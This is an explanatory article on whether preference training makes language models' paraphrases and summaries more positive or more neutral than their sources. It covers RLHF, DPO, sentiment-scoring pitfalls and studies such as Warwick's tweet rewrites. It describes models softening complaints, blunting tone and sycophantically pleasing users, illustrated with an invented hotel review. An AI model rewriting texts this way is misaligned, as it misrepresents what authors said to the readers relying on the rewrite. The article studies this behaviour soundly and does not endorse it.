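# Does preference training make AI paraphrases and summaries more positive than their sources?

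## The question, and how preference training works

Many people use large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, to paraphrase or summarise emails, reviews and reports. Developers train most chatbots partly on preferences. People compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Many people suspect that this training makes rewrites more positive than their sources, so that a complaint becomes milder and a mixed review becomes favourable. This suspicion combines several different changes of tone with a claim about their cause.

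### What "more optimistic" can mean

Take an invented hotel review and three rewrites that a model might produce.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | We stayed three nights. The room smelled of damp, the shower ran cold every morning, and the front desk ignored two requests for a repair. Breakfast was good. We will not be coming back. |
| Faithful | Over our three-night stay the room had a damp smell and we never got a warm shower in the morning. We asked reception twice for a repair and nobody responded. The breakfast was good, but we won't return. |
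| Softened | During our three nights the room was a little musty and the morning shower could have been warmer. Reception was slow to deal with our requests. Breakfast was good. We would probably look elsewhere next time. |
| Cheerful | We spent three nights here and really enjoyed the breakfast. The room has character, and with a few small repairs this could be a lovely place to stay. |

Valence is how positive or negative a text is. A word list or a trained classifier scores it, usually on a scale from -1 to +1. If the original scores -0.6, a faithful rewrite changes the words but still scores about -0.6.

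The softened rewrite might score -0.2. It still mentions every complaint, but it changes the smell of damp to "a little musty" and describes staff who ignored two requests as slow. Softening means keeping criticism or bad news but wording it more mildly or leaving part of it out. "Slow" is also a small factual error, since it implies that somebody eventually came.

The cheerful rewrite might score +0.6. It drops the complaints and reverses the guest's verdict, so a reader sorting texts as positive, neutral or negative would put it in a different class from the original. When a summary changes class in this way, it is called a framing change.

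The complaint alone cannot show whether a model makes every text more positive or more neutral, so the scores below, also invented, include a glowing review as well.

| | Complaint | Glowing review | Average change | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | -0.6 | +0.8 | | 1.4 |
| Rewrites with an upward shift | -0.2 | +0.9 | +0.25 | 1.1 |
| Rewrites with blunting | -0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

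An upward shift means that rewrites are more positive than their sources on average, whatever the valence of the source. Blunting means that rewrites of both negative and positive sources are closer to neutral than the originals. The complaint moves by the same amount in both rows, so only the glowing review distinguishes the two patterns. A researcher who tests only complaints will therefore find more positive rewrites under either pattern. Sentiment variance, the spread of valence scores, also falls in both rows, so a fall in variance does not show the direction of a shift.

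Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is answering. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as unwarranted agreement with users, and notes that researchers have applied the term to cases as different as false factual claims, people's conduct in personal quarrels, and political opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not the user is right.

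A paraphrase can be more positive than its source without being sycophantic. If a guest who wrote a negative hotel review asks for the paraphrase, a sycophantic model would keep the complaint harsh or make it harsher. If the hotel's manager asks, the model would tend to make it more cheerful. Sycophancy therefore predicts that the tone will depend on who is asking, which can be tested by using the same review and changing who asks for the paraphrase.

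A model can word a reply gently without giving up its judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can acknowledge why the user likes the poem and still point out important flaws, whereas it would abandon its judgement if it went on to call the poem excellent. In conversation, the gentle and honest reply may well be the best one. Paraphrase is harder, because the severity of the guest's words is part of what the guest said, and milder wording loses some of that severity even when it keeps every fact.

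### Paraphrase and summary

A paraphrase restates a text in other words and must keep everything in it, including how strongly it makes its points. A change in tone is therefore an error unless the person asking wanted it. A reader can usually trace the change to particular phrases, as with "a little musty".

A summary must leave things out, and it can change the tone just through what it selects. The original review contains three complaints, one compliment and a verdict, and a very short summary has room for perhaps two or three of these. "Damp room, cold shower, repair requests ignored" and "A three-night stay with a good breakfast" would both pass a claim-by-claim check against the review, and neither softens any statement in it. But the first summary's valence is well below zero, and the second's is above zero.

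The right tone for a summary is also harder to decide in advance. A summary of one review should presumably be about as positive as the review itself. If 150 of two hundred hotel reviews are praise and 50 are complaints, one reader might want complaints to take up a quarter of the summary. Another might want to hear about bedbugs first, even if only three guests found them. Leaving material out can make a summary more negative than its source as easily as more positive, so omission alone is not evidence of a positive slant.

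### From base model to reward model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt and may not answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the hotel review and a request to paraphrase it, a base model might write another review or the manager's reply.

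Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect example answers and train the base model to predict them, with the same kind of next-word objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage recipe became the standard one. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them machine-written. If the example paraphrases are courteous, the model can pick up that tone before anyone has compared two answers.

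Preference training starts from those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each step. For the helpfulness data, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Data of this kind record which answer people preferred, but not why.

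Few of the judgements concern rewriting. Among the customer prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data, 6.6% asked for a rewrite and 4.2% for a summary, while 45.6% asked for open-ended generation. The way a model paraphrases may therefore come largely from judgements about other tasks. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for the direct methods described below now get their preferences from a strong language model that rates other models' output, rather than from people.

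People cannot judge every answer that a model generates during training, so developers fit a reward model to the judgements they have. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe it as a proxy for human preferences: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. What connects such numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e to the power r, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, gives the usual form:

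P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) - r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

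Suppose raters compared the softened hotel rewrite with the faithful one and chose the softened one six times in ten. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points in favour of softening. During training, the reward model's loss on each pair is -log sigmoid(r(chosen) - r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Pairs where the model scores the rejected answer higher therefore cause most of the adjustment.

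### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the next stage the SFT model generates answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its aim is to find the model that maximises

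E[r(x, y)] - β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt and y is an answer to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- π is the model in training, or more exactly the probability that it gives to each possible answer.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over answers that π itself generates.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model.
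- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.
- β is a positive number that developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue reward.

The second term is the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model produces the softened rewrite one time in a hundred, and the model in training now produces it one time in ten. The natural logarithm of that tenfold increase is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off the reward for that answer.

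*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons for including such a term when training a language model this way. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters judged, and a reward for style does not by itself keep writing coherent or on topic. In one of the paper's tasks, a model was rewarded for writing positive continuations of book excerpts. The positive tone was intended there, whereas the question for paraphrases and summaries is whether it appears when nobody has asked for it.

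The reference model is usually the SFT model, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to the tone SFT produced, which may already differ from the base model's. Because the penalty measures overall distance from the reference model, the objective favors preserving a source text's tone only if the reward does. If r even slightly favors pleasant wording, the output can shift toward it.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

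Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route to the same objective, known as DPO. Their derivation begins with the model that maximises the objective exactly. For that model, the reward of an answer must equal β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the prompt's term cancels. What remains contains no reward model:

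P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) - β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed set of answer pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, with β playing the same role as in RLHF. Only this relative change matters. Lambert points out that the probability of both answers can therefore fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text that no rater judged. DPO learns from the same kind of judgements as RLHF, so a bias toward pleasant wording in the data can reach the model through either method.

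### Two questions

A researcher can test whether rewrites differ in tone from their sources by having any finished chatbot rewrite a set of texts and scoring the valence of both versions. But this test cannot show whether preference training caused any difference.

Preference training is only one of several possible causes of a chatbot's positive wording. Developers also choose the text that trains the base model and the examples used for SFT. Recent recipes, as Lambert describes them, add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some merge several specialised models into one. Bai and colleagues skipped the usual SFT stage. A system prompt, which is an operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, may ask for a friendly manner. The task itself may also have an effect, because a request for a "professional" paraphrase invites mild wording from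 human writers too.

The most direct way to test whether preference training causes the shift is to compare one model just before and just after that training, giving both versions the same sources and instructions. If the sources have an average tone score of -0.6, the SFT model's rewrites average -0.3 and the preference-trained model's rewrites average -0.25, then preference training accounts for only 0.05 of the total shift of 0.35. Someone who tested only the finished model might attribute the whole shift to preference training. Comparing the finished model with the base model would not solve this problem, because the difference would include the effects of both SFT and preference training. A base model also may not produce a paraphrase at all unless the prompt includes worked examples.

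## How a change of tone is measured

One angry review and one glowing review are enough to tell an upward shift from blunting when the scores are invented, but real scores vary from pair to pair. A study therefore needs many pairs of source and rewrite, and a way to describe how the rewrite's score depends on the source's.

### A line through the pairs

The simplest description is a straight line:

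V_out = a + b V_in

In the line V_out = a + b × V_in, V_in is the valence of a source and V_out is the valence of its rewrite. The intercept a is the valence of the rewrite when the source is neutral, and it measures the upward shift. The slope b is the share of the difference in valence between two sources that remains after rewriting. Faithful rewrites have a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope below 1 is blunting. In the hotel example, the row labelled as an upward shift has a = 0.27 and b = 0.79, so it also contains some blunting. The blunting row has a = 0.06 and b = 0.43.

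Suppose a model's rewrites follow the line with a = 0.05 and b = 0.7.

| Source | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| -0.8 | -0.51 | +0.29 |
| -0.4 | -0.23 | +0.17 |
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| +0.17 | +0.17 | 0 |
| +0.4 | +0.33 | -0.07 |
| +0.8 | +0.61 | -0.19 |

Rewriting leaves a score unchanged at the fixed point, a / (1 - b), which here is 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17. Scores below this point rise and scores above it fall. The same equation applies to averages, so a corpus averaging -0.4 rises by 0.17 and one averaging +0.4 falls by 0.07. A researcher testing this model on angry tweets would call it optimistic, while one testing it on hotel praise would call it pessimistic, even though both measured it correctly. An average change is therefore hard to interpret without the average valence of the sources.

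Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, fitted the same kind of line to chains of rewrites. A model rewrote a text, then repeatedly rewrote its own output, for 50 steps in all, and they regressed the final score on the first. They call the line's fixed point an attractor and use 1 minus the slope as its strength. If each rewrite followed the invented line above, a source at -0.8 would move to -0.51, then -0.31, then -0.16, and eventually settle near 0.17. A slope measured over 50 steps is not comparable with a slope measured over one. If every step followed the same line, a slope of 0.7 over the whole chain would mean a slope of about 0.993 per rewrite, which is almost no blunting.

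A straight line can also fit badly because valence stops at +1. A review at 0.95 has almost no room to rise, so a model that raised every text by the same amount, up to that limit, would still produce a slope below 1. If all the sources are complaints, the intercept is extrapolated to neutral texts that nobody tested.

Percentage changes are a worse measure of tone shift than a poorly fitting line. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts and divided each change in valence by the absolute valence of the original. For Llama 3.1, the mean change was +628.55% and the median was -14.59%, while average valence fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114. Dividing by scores close to zero distorts the mean in this way. If a source scores 0.01 and its rewrite scores 0.11, the increase is 1,000%. Huber and Niklaus trace one outlier to a single essay with a score of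 almost exactly zero.

### Classes, variance and divergence

Many studies count framing changes. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found them in 16.0% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews. That number has no direction, but their table of transitions supplies one:

| Change of class | Share of all summaries |
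|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 1.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2% |

Upward moves total 7.9% and downward moves 8.1%, so there is almost no net change among the 16% of summaries that changed class. But these are shares of all summaries, and the classes may differ greatly in size, which can hide differences in how often each class changes. If 700 of the reviews were positive and 150 negative (invented numbers), 11% of the positive reviews and 26% of the negative ones would have become neutral. Dividing each row of the table by the number of sources in that class avoids this problem. No table of classes can show that a complaint has become milder if it is still classed as negative.

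In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) measure sentiment variance within a text. For English, they report that it falls from 0.72 in the sources to 0.54 in the summaries of a model trained with RLHF. If a study instead measures variance across texts, and every rewrite falls exactly on a line with slope b, the variance of the rewrites is b² times that of the sources. A slope of 0.7 roughly halves it. The intercept doesn't affect the variance, so variance can't show whether the rewrites became more positive or more negative. Variances also depend heavily on how a study scores and groups its texts, so only figures from the same comparison should be compared. For example, Krasitskii and colleagues give the RLHF model's variance as 0.121 in a later comparison with DPO.

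The same paper uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the whole distribution of source scores, P, with the distribution of summary scores, Q:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL divergence, also used in the KL penalty, here compares the distribution of valence scores in the sources with that in the rewrites. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it was 0.18 for the English summaries. It does not show whether the tone became more positive or more negative. If the sources are 40% negative, 20% neutral and 40% positive, the divergence is the same whether rewriting changes those shares to 20%, 20% and 60% or to 60%, 20% and 20%. The measure also ignores which rewrite belongs to which source, so a model that turned every complaint into praise and all praise into complaints would score zero on a corpus with equal amounts of each.

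Measuring similarity of meaning cannot replace measuring tone. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) plots the similarity between articles and their paraphrases against the change in sentiment, and many paraphrases with high similarity scores had shifted in tone. A positive value on the paper's shift score means that the paraphrase is more negative than the original, which is the opposite of most other shift scores.

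### Word lists

All of these measures start from a valence score, which studies of rewriting often get from VADER, a free word-list tool. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from -4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" has a score of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. A few rules then adjust the scores for negation, capitals, exclamation marks and words such as "very", and give more weight to sentiment that comes after "but".

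The last step squeezes the sum of the adjusted word scores, s, into the range from -1 to +1. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, implement it as

valence = s / √(s² + 15)

VADER adds word scores instead of averaging them, so a text's length affects its score. Word scores that sum to 4 give 0.72. A text nearly three times as long, with pleasant words at the same density, might sum to 11 and get 0.94. Likewise, sums of -4 and -11 give -0.72 and -0.94. If a summariser shortened praise and complaints from the longer length to the shorter one and kept their tone per word, the praise would fall by 0.22 and the complaints would rise by 0.22. The slope of summary scores against source scores would be 0.76, entirely because of the change in length.

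The formula also flattens at the ends. Softening a complaint by three points moves the score from -0.72 to -0.25 if the words originally summed to -4, but only from -0.94 to -0.90 if they summed to -11. A long complaint can therefore become much milder with little change in its score. VADER's *About the Scoring* describes the score as a measure for a single sentence, and the tool's README mentions splitting longer texts into sentences. Averaging the sentence scores removes most of the length effect.

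Averaging does not correct errors on words that the list handles badly. VADER multiplies the score of a negated word by -0.74, so "not great" counts as -2.3, almost the same as "horrible". It therefore scores "The room was horrible" at -0.54 and "The room was not great" at -0.51. Most readers would call the second sentence much milder, and a study of paraphrase needs to detect this kind of softening. A complaint such as "We asked reception twice and nobody came" may contain no word with a strong score.

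Whether a shift in score counts as a framing change also depends on where the boundaries between negative, neutral and positive are set. Hutto and Gilbert count scores above 0.05 as positive and scores below -0.05 as negative, while the tool's scoring page gives 0.5 and -0.5. The softened hotel review went from -0.6 to -0.2, so it stays negative under the 0.05 boundaries but becomes neutral under the 0.5 boundaries, which counts as a framing change.

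### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It can use context that a word list ignores, so it is more likely to classify "nobody came" correctly. Its accuracy also depends on how closely its training texts resemble the texts it scores. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify tweets. The model mislabelled 27.3% of neutral posts in the tweet dataset it had learned from, and 57.2% of neutral comments in GoEmotions, a dataset from a different platform.

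A language-model judge needs no training examples, only an instruction to rate or classify the text. Chen and colleagues gave the same neutral posts to five such models, all of them now old. The share of neutral tweets misclassified ranged from 62.5% for GPT-4-turbo to 90.2% for a small Gemma model. GPT-3.5, for example, classed surprise that tomorrow would be Monday as negative, explaining that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. The direction of the errors depended on the dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo called 63.5% of the neutral tweets positive and 21.9% negative, but on GoEmotions it called 32.8% positive and 42.7% negative. Part of the gap between RoBERTa and the judges probably arose because RoBERTa had been trained on these annotators' use of the word "neutral" and the judges had not.

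Errors on neutral text are a particular problem for studies of rewriting. In the GPT-3.5-turbo results above, 14.4 of the 16 percentage points are changes into or out of the neutral class, and Alessa and colleagues used one judge, GPT-4o-mini, for every label. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a trained classifier, FinBERT. Across all the models and prompts tested, positive and negative labels stayed the same after rewriting more often than neutral ones did. The rewrites may have added sentiment to neutral sentences, or FinBERT may be less consistent on them, and agreement scores alone cannot show which.

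Newer judges make fewer mistakes, at least when there is no neutral class. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on negative (one- or two-star) and positive (four- or five-star) Amazon reviews, leaving out three-star reviews. In French, each model classed 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. Most of the positive reviews they got wrong were by satisfied customers who mentioned a problem, using a word such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). If a summary left out the problem, such a judge could report a change from negative to positive even though the review was already positive.

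In the same study, the trained classifier mDeBERTa made the opposite error. It classified 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and 97% of these used indirect criticism or opened with something pleasant. The language models classified more than 80% of them correctly. A classifier with this weakness would score a softened complaint as praise, exaggerating the effect of softening, whereas VADER's treatment of "not great" would understate it.

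A constant bias distorts the results less. If a scorer adds the same amount c to every text's score, the average change stays correct because c cancels. The slope b is also correct, but the intercept rises by c(1 - b). With c = 0.2 and b = 0.7, an intercept of 0.05 rises by 0.06 to 0.11.

Judges can also respond to information about a text that has nothing to do with its tone. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated texts an average of 0.279 points higher when the label named a rival company's model, while Google's model rated them 0.175 points lower. *BiasScope* (2026) lists related tendencies, including preferences for longer or shorter texts or for a particular sentiment, and a change of standards when the judge learns that a text has been revised. These findings concern ratings of quality, and ratings of valence may be less sensitive. Hiding which text is the source and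 which is the rewrite takes almost no effort, so researchers who use a judge have little reason not to do it.

### Regression to the mean

Random scoring errors can produce a slope below 1 even when every rewrite is faithful. Suppose the true valences of a set of reviews have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the scorer adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Errors then make up a share k = 0.04 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.2 of the variance in the source scores. Some reviews are in the lowest-scoring group only because their errors were negative, and some are in the highest only because their errors were positive. A faithful paraphrase uses different words, so it gets a new error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. On average, scores therefore rise in the lowest group and fall in the highest. The measured slope is the true slope times (1 - k), which here is 0.8 instead of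 1.

The intercept is also wrong, because the fitted line always passes through the two averages. If the sources averaged +0.4, the intercept would be +0.08, which looks like an upward shift, and if they averaged -0.4, it would be -0.08, even though the average change is zero in both cases.

Medical researchers have often met this problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood-pressure drugs that seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial readings. The pattern disappeared when a more suitable analysis was used. *Consequences of measurement error in qPCR telomere data* reports a simulation in which the same individuals are measured twice and nothing changes in between. As the measurement error grows, the line through the points becomes flatter.

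Chiolero and colleagues recommend a correction by Blomqvist when only two measurements exist. For the line used here, the correction divides the measured slope by (1 - k). A measured slope of 0.7 becomes 0.875 if k is 0.2, and 1 if k is 0.3, which would mean there was no blunting. The correction requires an accurate estimate of k. VADER always gives the same text the same score, so repeated scoring will not reveal its errors, and a researcher has to compare its scores with ratings by people. The formula also assumes that the errors on source and rewrite are independent. A paraphrase that keeps the word "damp" will probably keep whatever error the scorer makes on "damp", so measurement error may distort the slope less than the formula implies.

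Comparing the spread of the two sets of scores gives a rough check for blunting. The slope equals the correlation between the scores times the ratio of their standard deviations. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates this with the heights of parents and children. A correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 inches for children give a slope of 0.7, even though the children's heights vary more. Blunting should make the rewrites' scores less spread out than the sources', whereas scoring noise of equal size in both sets should not. The check can miss blunting if a model makes some texts more positive and others more negative for reasons unrelated to their original tone, because those changes add spread.

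Selecting sources by their scores makes the problem worse. If a researcher uses VADER both to pick the most negative reviews and to score their paraphrases, the scores will almost certainly rise somewhat. It is safer to choose the reviews by star rating or with a different scorer. Krasitskii and colleagues kept only texts that a classifier gave a clear sentiment, which could partly explain why sentiment varied less in the summaries than in the sources. It would not explain a difference between two models that summarised the same texts.

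### Controls

A sound study of tone therefore needs at least four controls.

- **Human rewrites of the same texts.** People soften and omit things too, and a scorer makes errors on their rewrites as well. If human paraphrases have a slope of 0.85 and the model's have a slope of 0.7, only the difference belongs to the model. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* contains a medical equivalent. Patients who took a placebo twice showed a slope of -0.153 between their first result and the later change, against -0.691 with the drug, which indicates how much of the drug's apparent pattern was regression to the mean.
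- **Matched length.** *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of how rewriting alters meaning, instructs its models to stay within 15% of the source's length. For VADER even that is loose, since 15% more words of the same kind can lift a score from 0.72 to 0.77. A summary cannot match its source, but a model's summaries can match the length of human ones.
- **More than one scorer.** A word list and a language-model judge tend to fail on different sentences, so a shift that both find is more credible. Two judges are a weaker check on each other: the three models that Rajiv and colleagues tested agreed on more than 98% of reviews, and in French they shared the same bias. Human ratings of a sample can settle disagreements and supply an estimate of k.
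- **The same model before and after preference training.** In this comparison, errors in the source scores affect both lines alike. This is the only one of the four controls that bears on the cause of a shift; the others help establish that there is a shift to explain.

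## What happens to tone in paraphrase

Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal, a team centred on Warwick Business School, had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the valence of each version with the original's. PNAS Nexus published the study in February 2025, but IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* had covered a first version in October 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

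### Movement toward neutral from both ends

In the first version of the study, GPT-4 rephrased the tweets, and VADER scored the sentiment of the originals and the rewrites. According to Warwick Business School, most scores moved toward neutral, whether the tweet was positive or negative, and the scores varied less after rewriting. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports that, for the published paper, the researchers also tried several models, including more advanced ones, and a range of prompts. The rewrites were more neutral every time, even when the prompt told the model to preserve the original sentiment. Amazon product reviews showed a similar effect, so it is not limited to Twitter or climate change.

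The tone changed even when the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep the original sentiment. This rules out the easiest explanation, that the model uses milder wording because people who want a text rephrased often want it tidied up as well.

Some of the change could still come from the scoring. Regression to the mean pulls extreme scores toward the middle whatever the model or prompt, so agreement across models and prompts doesn't rule it out. Statistical significance doesn't rule it out either, because even a trivial change would be significant in a sample of 50,000 tweets. If the changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure), their average would have a standard error of about 0.002. The fall in variation is better evidence of blunting, since scoring noise alone should not cause it.

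Capitals and punctuation may also contribute. VADER scores "The room was HORRIBLE!!!" at about -0.73, against -0.54 for the same sentence without the capitals and exclamation marks. Tweets often contain this kind of emphasis and polished paraphrases rarely do, so a model can make a tweet less intense without replacing any words. This still blunts the tone, because the writer's emphasis is lost, but it is a different fault from changing "horrible" to "disappointing".

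The team also repeated earlier studies of public feeling about climate change with rephrased tweets and got notably different results. Uniform blunting would mostly shrink the differences that such studies report. If rewriting keeps 60% of any difference in valence, a gap of 0.20 between two regions becomes 0.12. Uneven use of AI could do more damage by making opinion appear to differ where it does not. If tweets from two regions would both average -0.5, but half the people in one region use a model that raises theirs to -0.3, that region's average becomes -0.4.

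ScienceBlog describes the neutralising effect as apparently inherent in how the models work. Agreement among several finished models only weakly supports this, because they tend to share a training recipe as well as a basic design.

### When negative tweets move further

In the 2023 statement from Warwick Business School, Eshghi said that positive tweets moved closer to neutral but that the movement of negative tweets was "more pronounced". He called the result an "overall shift towards positivity". The study therefore seems to show both a shift towards neutral and a shift towards positivity, but whether it does depends on how positive or negative the tweets were originally and how many there were of each kind.

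Suppose that rewriting changes two groups of tweets like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Source | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tweets | -0.6 | -0.3 | +0.3 |
| Positive tweets | +0.6 | +0.4 | -0.2 |

With equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, the average rises by 0.05. If 60% of the tweets are positive, the two changes cancel out and the average stays the same. If 80% are positive, it falls by 0.10. Product reviews are often mostly favourable, so an average increase for tweets would not imply one for reviews.

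In this example the two groups start equally far from neutral, so the larger movement of the negative tweets shows a small upward shift in addition to the blunting. It would not show this if the negative tweets were more extreme to begin with. Suppose they average -0.7 and the positive ones +0.4, and rewriting leaves every tweet with 60% of its original score. The negative tweets rise by 0.28, to -0.42, and the positive ones fall by 0.16, to +0.24. With equal numbers of each, the overall average rises by 0.06, even though the rewriting does not favour positive wording.

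Eshghi's statement fits both examples. Deciding between them would require comparing negative and positive tweets with equally strong scores, or checking what happens to neutral ones. Until then, blunting is the safer description of the Warwick results, though there may also be an upward shift.

### Sources that start out mildly positive

If blunting is the main effect, rewriting a mostly positive set of texts should lower its average score. Huber and Niklaus provide a test, because the English arguments they asked models to improve were mildly positive, with average scores between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the collection. The collections included student essays, three successive drafts of another set of student essays, and very short argumentative texts in English and German.

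They looked most closely at a version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had given further preference training, and put three worked examples in its prompt. They counted a shift as positive or negative if it exceeded 20% of the source's score. Of the shifts, 46.16% were negative, 27.44% were positive and 26.40% were neutral. The counts printed beside these figures give slightly different percentages, but in the same order. The threshold is low for texts like these, since a source at 0.11 has to fall by only 0.022 to count as a negative shift. The 46% therefore includes changes that no reader would notice.

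The average valence also fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114. The mean percentage shift, +628.55%, is positive only because sources with scores near zero inflate it. Huber and Niklaus report that the average change in polarity is -11% when one such essay is excluded.

All the models they analysed made the English texts less positive, and they conclude that the models moved texts toward neutral and had no positivity bias. The averages don't quite establish the move toward neutral. Rewrites that kept 86% of each source's valence would take the average from 0.132 to 0.114, but so would rewrites that lowered every text by 0.018. Distinguishing the two would require clearly negative sources, and a collection of student essays with a mildly positive average probably contains few of them. The evidence against a positivity bias is stronger, at least for English, because an upward shift large enough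 to matter should have raised the average, which fell.

The student drafts also provide a rough human control. The students revised their first draft with the help of expert feedback, and the average valence stayed at 0.11, to two decimal places, across all three drafts. The models' revision lowered the average, though the difference is small, perhaps one or two hundredths on a scale from -1 to +1.

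The German texts are an exception. Huber and Niklaus report a strong shift toward positive sentiment in these texts, similar across all the models. A different tool scored the German texts, giving separate probabilities for negative, neutral and positive sentiment, which averaged 0.19, 0.77 and 0.04 in the originals. The low starting point matters again because the paper plots changes as percentages, so a rise in the positive probability from 0.04 to 0.08 would appear as a 100% increase. The German texts were also very short, and the models generally lengthened short texts while shortening the essays, so added material may have supplied some of the positive wording. This is still the clearest shift toward positive sentiment in the study, but its size is uncertain.

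### Text that models write themselves

Huber and Niklaus were looking for a positivity bias because earlier work had reported one. They define it as a tendency for generated text to be more positive than human text, which concerns what a model writes when it has no source to preserve. O'Donoghue's *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* made this kind of comparison in two parts. The paper compared human and machine answers to the same questions, and it compared texts from psychology experiments with analogous stories written by a language model. Two sentiment tools generally rated the machine text slightly more positive, but an analogous story can differ in tone from the original without being a bad paraphrase.

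Findings conflict even for generated text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that AI text consistently contains more neutral sentiment than human text, but that studies disagree about which has more positive or negative sentiment. Generated news articles contained less fear and anger than human ones, but generated hotel reviews were more emotional than those by real guests. A model that writes an enthusiastic hotel review on request may still make someone else's review less enthusiastic when paraphrasing it, so a model's tone in one task does not predict its tone in the other.

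One simple explanation could reconcile much of this evidence, including findings of slightly positive text in one setting and blunted tone in another. A model may have a default tone that is close to neutral but slightly positive, and its rewrites may fall somewhere between the source's tone and this default. Text without a source would then be slightly positive, complaints would become milder, and strong praise would become weaker. Texts that began just above neutral would barely change, and could move either way depending on the default. This explanation is speculative, and the default may well vary with the genre and the prompt.

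### Removing an insult and changing an opinion

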